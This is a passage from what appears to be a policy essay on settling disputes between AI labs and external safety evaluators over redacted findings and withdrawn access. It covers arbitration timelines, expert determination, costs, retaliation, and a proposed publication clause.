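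Temporary silence can also last a long time. More than 15 months after the order, Wynn-Williams sued to have it lifted. Her lawyers argue that it exceeds the arbitrator's powers and is an unconstitutional restraint on speech that no court could have imposed. Meta replies that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports. A federal judge heard the arguments within eight weeks of her filing. If she wins, labs in California may find it harder to silence an evaluator through an arbitrator's order.

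The evaluator would do better to ask for a narrower order than one allowing publication. An emergency arbitrator could order the lab to keep the tested version of the model and its logs, or forbid it to claim that the evaluator had found nothing serious. Neither order would reveal confidential information. The ICC's new rules also allow a preliminary order to stop a party from frustrating the application, if necessary before that party knows of the request. The ICC (2026) says this might help when a party could destroy evidence. A lab could use the same rule to keep an evaluator quiet until the emergency arbitrator had ruled.

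### Waiting for the award

Ordinary ICC arbitrations that ended in a final award in 2025 took 27 months on average, with a median of 23. In 2024, the average was 26 months and the median was 22, according to HSF Kramer (2025). The ICC's figures include any pauses the parties agreed to, so parties who avoided pauses could finish faster. Even so, the lab would probably have replaced the model long before the award.

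The ICC's expedited procedure uses a single arbitrator in most cases and requires an award within six months of the first procedural conference. It applies automatically to disputes worth up to $4 million under agreements made since June 2026, and the parties can choose it for any dispute. In 2025 arbitrators delivered 65% of expedited awards on or around the deadline. Appointing the tribunal took around three months on average in earlier expedited cases, according to a law-firm review on Mondaq, and the conference can take place up to 15 days after that. An evaluator that filed on day 1 could expect an award around day 290, with roughly a one-in-three chance of waiting longer.

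A redaction dispute would suit this procedure fairly well, because the evaluator already has the struck text and needs few of the lab's other documents. An ICC factsheet (2026) on cases from 2017 to 2024 shows that 79% involved no document production and only 54.4% had a hearing. A dispute about refused access would suit the procedure much less, because the evaluator would need the lab's documents. Parties filed expert reports in just 5.2% of those cases, so an arbitrator without technical knowledge might have to judge the trade-secret claim without help.

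Since June 2026 the ICC has also offered a highly expedited procedure, with an award due three months after the conference. The lab would have 30 days to send its whole defence, and the arbitrator would hold the conference within a week of receiving the file. If nobody is late, the award should arrive around day 130. But both sides have to agree to this procedure, and the lab has no reason to agree after day 0, so the evaluator needs to get the lab's consent in the original agreement.

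### Asking an expert

The invented agreement names a security specialist to decide whether a passage contains a trade secret. The lab sends its reasons by day 3, and the specialist decides by day 6. If the agreement named no one, the lab and the evaluator would have to search, in the week before a release, for someone they both trusted, and that could easily take longer than the decision.

The specialist can settle the dispute in this example only because the question under the agreement is narrow. If the lab claimed a right to remove the 9% even though it wasn't secret, the specialist should send the dispute to an arbitrator.

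OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have experts decide a much larger question, whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the answer. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

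That panel seems to be gone. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention a panel, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The signed contract is not public, so part of the clause may survive. There is no public sign that the panel ever decided anything.

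The panel is therefore a poor precedent for private technical judgment, though its end is instructive. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake chose fixed dates and a cap on payments over an expert opinion about a vague term. An earlier version of their deal, which Willison also describes, had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, which an accountant could at least measure. Deciding whether a paragraph reveals how a log works is much closer to measuring profits than to deciding whether a system is AGI. The panel's end also shows that companies that create such a panel can abolish it whenever both find it inconvenient.

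The ICC's work on internet domain names is a better model for openness, and it suggests that quick private decisions by specialists don't have to be secret. The ICC appoints experts to decide certain objections to new domain endings, and it has published all their decisions on public-interest and community objections from the 2012 round online.

### What the evaluator could win

In the example, a declaration that the lab had no right to remove the finding would be enough, because the evaluator already has the text and could publish it immediately. If the lab then sued, the evaluator could use the decision as its defence. This is why expert determination works well here, even though a court can't usually confirm an expert's decision as it would an arbitral award.

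Restoring access is harder, because only the lab can do it. By the time of an award, the lab may have deleted the tested version of the model or reassigned the staff who understood it. The order would also have to specify which systems the evaluator could open, and for how long. Courts enforce arbitrators' orders to act or refrain from acting, but they may enforce only part of an order. A California federal judge upheld part of an arbitrator's order that stopped a Tesla supplier from selling certain battery equipment to others, and told the arbitrator to reconsider the rest, according to Law360's *Tesla Keeps Part Of Arbitration Award In Battery IP Feud*.

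Damages would be small because the evaluator has lost little more than staff time. The two sides could instead agree in advance on a fixed sum for each breach. Meta is using this method against Wynn-Williams and seeking $50,000 for each alleged violation of her agreement, according to her lawsuit, as described in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026). That amount is frightening for an individual, but a large lab could pay it every day for a year with little effect on its finances.

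A fixed sum big enough to worry a lab could be hard to enforce, because California courts reject any that bears no reasonable relation to the harm the parties could have expected. An evaluator that loses almost no money would struggle to defend $10 million, but could more easily defend the cost of repeating the six-week assessment with another team. The agreement should also make such sums payable only by the lab, or the evaluator could owe a ruinous sum for a careless sentence in a blog post.

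### Who decides, and what they may see

If the parties can't agree on a single arbitrator, the ICC picks one. It asks each side to list the people and organisations a candidate should check for conflicts of interest. In AI this list could be long, because a qualified candidate may own shares in one lab, have former students at another and have taken a grant from the evaluator's main donor.

Few arbitrators have the right technical background, and the institutions can't yet offer much help. The ICC received 25 requests under its rules for experts in 2025, most from construction and energy. Labs and evaluators could agree on a list of perhaps ten people before any dispute arises, half lawyers who know arbitration and half engineers who know model testing. A panel of three could then include both, but it would cost more and take longer to appoint.

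If the evaluator had tested the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the struck passage might be classified, and the arbitrator would need a government security clearance. That can take months, and people can't apply for one on their own. Under the ICC's default rules, a sole arbitrator cannot have the same nationality as either party, so two American organisations could end up with a foreign arbitrator who cannot see the evidence. The ICC can waive the rule only if neither side objects. An agreement that might cover classified work should waive it from the start and name people who already hold clearances.

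### Who pays

An applicant for emergency relief at the ICC pays $50,000 up front and may recover it later. If the ICC valued the main dispute at $1 million, the institution and the arbitrator would together cost roughly $34,000 to $74,000 under its fee scales for expedited cases, and each side would normally advance half. Lawyers usually cost a good deal more than this. A redaction has no obvious monetary value, but that alone doesn't rule out a claim, since about 8% of the ICC's new cases in 2025 had no stated value.

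If the lab refuses to advance its half, the ICC may ask the evaluator to pay it. If the money still doesn't arrive, the ICC can treat the claim as withdrawn. In 2025, non-payment accounted for 11% of the 346 withdrawals before a final award.

Commercial funders won't help much, because they pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the damages, and this dispute involves hardly any. A foundation might pay because it wants the finding published. The ICC requires a party to disclose outside funders with an economic interest in the result. That rule usually wouldn't cover a foundation, but an evaluator that promotes itself as independent should name the foundation anyway, particularly if the foundation's money comes from people who own shares in a rival lab.

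The simplest solution is for the lab to pay the institution and the arbitrator whatever the result, unless the arbitrator finds that the evaluator brought the claim in bad faith. California courts already make employers pay most of these costs when they require employees to arbitrate. The evaluator would still have to pay its own lawyers and risk annoying a company it wants to work with again, which should discourage the weak claims a lab might worry about.

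### Retaliation and claims by the lab

After the dispute, the lab may not invite the evaluator back, which usually breaches nothing. OpenAI, for example, could probably drop the follow-up that Transluce plans for 2027 without owing Transluce anything, because the two have not finalised the details. A lab that approves embedded staff, as OpenAI does, could also turn down the researchers who pressed the complaint.

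An agreement covering several assessments would protect the evaluator better than a six-week one. It could require the lab to give written reasons if it cancels or narrows the work within a year of a claim, and let the evaluator say publicly that the work was cancelled. A lab with a good reason would lose little by stating it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would also make it less useful to drop a difficult one.

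The lab can bring claims too. If the evaluator loses patience and publishes the finding on day 7, the lab could seek an emergency order by day 12 and claim damages for any trade secret the text revealed. Its losses might be real and large, unlike the evaluator's, and a small nonprofit might not survive the award. The lab might also try to involve others, as Meta did when it named the publishers of *Careless People* in its arbitration, although they had never signed the severance agreement, according to PPC Land. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A safe harbour in the contract could mean that the evaluator owes no damages for publishing a passage that the named expert had cleared.

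### A draft publication clause

A clause that names an expert, sets a five-day limit and gives advance consent to highly expedited arbitration would solve the problem of delay. The following plain-language terms address what the public would learn.

1. **Notice.** When either of us starts an expert determination, an arbitration or a court case under this agreement, either of us may publish our names, the date, the model and whether the dispute concerns access, redaction, publication or payment. Neither of us may publish the disputed text at this point.
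2. **Decision.** The arbitrator or expert will publish the decision and the reasons for it within 30 days. The lab may propose cuts within ten days. A neutral person, whom we name when we sign, will decide on each cut, and may remove only trade secrets and details that would help someone misuse a model. The disputed words stay hidden until then.
3. **Regulators.** Each of us, and anyone who works for us, may report a safety concern in confidence to the government bodies listed in this agreement. They need no permission and need not tell the other side.
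4. **Settlement.** We may keep the amount of any payment secret. We must publish any settlement or later change that affects what the evaluator may examine or publish about safety. An association of evaluators signs this paragraph with us and may enforce it, and we cannot change the paragraph without its consent.

A lab could fairly complain that an evaluator can use the notice against it. A dispute announced a week before a release looks like an accusation, and an award clearing the lab may come four months later. But the lab can publish its own short answer on the same day, and without a notice there may instead be an angry post like the one from Apollo's head of research, which no contract had tried to make neutral. The notice also has to come early because many cases never reach a decision, and a rule that published only awards would miss them. The ICC counted 444 final awards and 346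 withdrawals in 2025. Daily Jus (2026) reports that 49% of the AAA cases that settled that year closed before the arbitrator had earned any fee.

Under the second paragraph, the neutral person may mistakenly allow the publication of a way around a safeguard, which can't be undone. The agreement could let the lab ask a second specialist to check any passage about misuse, within five days. It should not give the lab the final decision, because that would put the evaluator back where it was on day 0.

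Engineers might be less frank with evaluators who can report freely to regulators, and that would be a real loss. But engineers already work beside colleagues whom whistleblower laws protect when they report certain dangers, and the paragraph covers only confidential reports to listed bodies. Brundage and colleagues would go further in some cases and give regulators the full, unredacted audit report.

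The fourth paragraph could make settlements rarer, because a lab that can't buy silence may decide to fight. Fewer settlements would hurt a small evaluator more than a lab. Keeping the payment secret preserves some of the incentive to settle, but probably not the part that matters most to a lab with a damaging finding to hide. The paragraph is still worth including, because a secret deal about safety terms would defeat the purpose of the other three. The association signs too, because otherwise the lab and the evaluator could agree to delete the paragraph just when it would apply.

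Labs may respond by granting less access. They don't have to let anyone in, and a lab that dislikes the clause can offer a shorter visit or choose an evaluator that doesn't ask for it. Access on poor terms can still be valuable, because an evaluator may persuade the lab's engineers to fix a problem the public never hears about. An evaluator that had to choose might reasonably give up the published reasons and keep the notice, which burdens the lab least and is hardest for the public to replace.

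But under the clause, hearings would stay closed, the lab would keep every genuine trade secret, and the evaluator would gain no new right to see the lab's systems. A lab that intends to follow its agreement should rarely need to worry about the clause. If a lab refuses even to let the public know that a dispute exists, readers should trust the resulting report less, and the evaluator should tell them about the refusal before starting work. A lab's threat to hire someone else would also be weaker if several evaluators used the same terms. Evaluators would need legal advice before agreeing with each other to refuse work without those terms, because competition law restricts joint boycotts. But a standards body such as the AI Evaluator Forum could publish the clause as a recommendation and let each evaluator decide whether to use it.
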